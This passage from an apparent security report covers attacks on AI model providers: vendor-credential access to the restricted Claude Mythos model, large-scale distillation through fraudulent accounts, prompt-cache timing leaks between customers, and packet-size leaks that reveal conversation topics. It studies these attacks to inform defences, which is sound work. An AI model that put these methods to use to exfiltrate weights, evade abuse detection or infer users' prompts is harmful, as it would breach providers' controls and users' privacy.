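The developer can't secure its customers' gateways, but it can offer keys that work only from a given network, for certain models and up to a set spending limit. Network restrictions break when customers move their machines. They also don't stop malware that makes calls from the victim's own server, though the spending limit still applies.

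### Claude Mythos and a vendor's access

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, but an outside group was using it within weeks. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April 2026. According to The Next Web, the group used a private Discord channel to collect information on unreleased models, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

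Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Bloomberg reported that a member of the group worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says the group combined this person's access with a guess about the model's location, based on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg found no use of the model for cyberattacks, but reported that the group still had access when the story appeared.

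The case resembles the April incident in which data-labelling contractors obtained an API key, and may be the same one, but these reports don't confirm that. None of them suggests that the group copied the weights.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's credential was genuine and the group only had to find the model's location. Anthropic could have refused the group by listing which people at each vendor may use which model, and by accepting their requests only from the vendor's managed machines. Vendors would find this annoying, because every new employee or machine would need an entry on the list, but it seems a reasonable requirement for a model that the developer considers too dangerous to sell openly.

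### Copying a model through its answers

A customer with a valid account can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most commercial terms forbid using distillation to build a competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

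| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It caught the MiniMax campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

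These claims come from Anthropic, which hasn't published the underlying data or estimated how much the three companies' models improved. Fortune (2026) reports the claims as allegations and describes the alleged conduct as violating corporate law, while Anthropic's post mentions only breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Identity checks can't stop this, because each account belongs to the program that uses it. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The requests would pass all five zero trust checks described earlier. The egress limit wouldn't help either. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers would come to 64 GB of text, which a limit of 4 MB per second would let out in under four and a half hours.

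The developer has to look for patterns across accounts instead. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar prompts at coordinated times, and it has built classifiers to detect such patterns. Resold access makes them harder to see. If a campaign divides its 24,000 accounts equally between the developer and three clouds, each seller sees only 6,000 and might not notice that they are connected.

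Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that these campaigns used most. These checks also burden honest students and researchers. Anthropic is working on ways to make answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers, but has published no results. One option is to hide the model's reasoning, though some customers want to read it to check the answer.

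None of these measures makes distillation impossible, because a rival can train its model on the same answers that customers pay for. A developer can still hope to make copying slower and more expensive.

### What a shared cache reveals

Customers with separate accounts can still leak information to each other through the machines they share. Many prompts begin with the same long text, such as a company's standing instructions. A prompt cache stores the key-value cache for this beginning, or prefix, so the server doesn't have to process it again and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If customers share the prompt cache, an attacker can send a guessed prefix and time the reply. A quick reply suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same prefix.

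Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for this in September and October 2024. Their prompts consisted of 5,000 random letters, so no real customer could have sent the same text. To produce a cache miss, the "attacker" account sent a new random prompt. To produce a hit, the "victim" account sent a prompt first, and the attacker then sent one that shared its first 95%. The researchers collected 250 response times of each kind and compared them with a standard statistical test:

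D = the largest value of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)] over all times t

Here F(t) is the share of requests that produced a first token within time t. Without caching, F(t) should be similar for both groups, so D should be close to zero. The researchers reported caching only if a difference that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising by chance, and they used an even stricter threshold when they ran several tests. They repeated the test with two accounts from the same user, from the same organisation and from different organisations.

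The researchers found caching at eight of the 17 companies. Seven of these shared caches between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude each shared cached data only within a customer's own organisation, as both companies had documented. At least five companies made changes after the researchers reported their findings.

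An attacker who already has a good guess at a prompt, such as a known contract template, can check whether someone has used it, but Gu and colleagues couldn't extract an unknown prompt word by word. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and each guess entered the cache and spoiled the next measurement. Detection was also no better than chance for very short prompts.

A reseller can unintentionally undo a provider's separation of caches. Fahey repeated the test in November and December 2025 with three providers that separate caches by organisation. The table shows whether two customers shared a cache.

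| Provider | Buying directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with their own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Not detected | Yes, in all requests | Not detected |
| Fireworks | Not detected | Yes, from response times | Not detected |
| OpenAI | Not detected | In 4.8% of requests | Not detected |

The results for Groq and OpenAI come from a count of cached tokens that the provider returns with each answer, so an attacker doesn't need to measure response times. Fahey warns that attackers might reconstruct whole prompts, but his experiment tested only whether a cache was shared. Gu and colleagues' failed attempts to reconstruct prompts are better evidence of whether this is possible.

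The same could happen in any service that sends many customers' requests under one account, including a company's own gateway. Customers who bring their own provider keys avoid this problem but lose the reseller's simpler billing and prices. A better solution would be for the reseller to pass on a separate label for each customer and the provider to keep a separate cache for each label, though both companies would have to change their software.

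For the provider, the remedies differ mainly in how much of the cache's benefit they give up:

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Separate cache for each organisation | Unrelated customers no longer benefit from each other's prompts |
| Separate cache for each user | Colleagues who send the same instructions each pay to process them |
| Delay cached answers to look uncached | Customers wait longer, though the provider still saves computing |
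| No cache | Everyone loses both the speed and the savings |

Gu and colleagues expect separate caches for each user to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. That may be too optimistic for coding agents, which send the same long instructions for every user.

In July 2026 a fault in LiteLLM interfered with caching for customers who used Claude Code through Bedrock. Among those who reported it, the share of cached text fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. Given such increases, few customers would agree to turn caching off, but separate caches for each organisation cost much less and seem well worth it.

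### What packet sizes reveal

Someone who watches the network can learn about a conversation without any account. Encryption hides the text of an answer but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so an observer can see the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both of Microsoft, tested whether this information reveals the topic. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi.

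The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added extra spaces to make each prompt unique so that caching wouldn't affect the results. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and times alone, holding out a fifth of the money-laundering questions for the final test.

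For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations they find with how often their matches are correct. They scored 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models, possibly because those services send more tokens in each message.

A government monitoring a whole country would have to find a few conversations among a great many. McDonald and Bar Or project that, with 10,000 other conversations for each target, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the targets on 17 models without a false alarm. If 100 conversations in a million concerned the target topic, the observer would correctly identify 5 to 20 people. The projection comes from a much smaller sample of rather similar questions on one topic, so real surveillance would probably make some mistakes, though dissidents would still have reason to worry.

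McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding to each message, sending several tokens at once, and inserting fake messages. Each remedy reduced the leak, but none removed it. Some providers have introduced initial countermeasures.

Sending several tokens at once is the least burdensome option, since it also lowers the service's traffic and only makes answers choppier for customers. Padding and fake messages use more bandwidth. At 25 tokens per message, an average of 100 bytes of padding would raise the example service's traffic from 8 MB per second to 12. If the traffic limit allowed for this, copying the 1 TB model would take about 23 hours instead of 35.

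The developer can avoid that trade-off by adding the padding at the gateway, after the answer has passed the limit around the inference servers. If the inference servers added the padding, a thief who controlled one could fill it with weights. But padding at the gateway protects only the connection to the customer. When a server in cloud C answers a prompt that entered through cloud A, the answer first crosses the connection between the two clouds unpadded. An observer there may see many customers' answers mixed together, which makes the sizes harder to interpret, but the developer should still send those tokens in groups.
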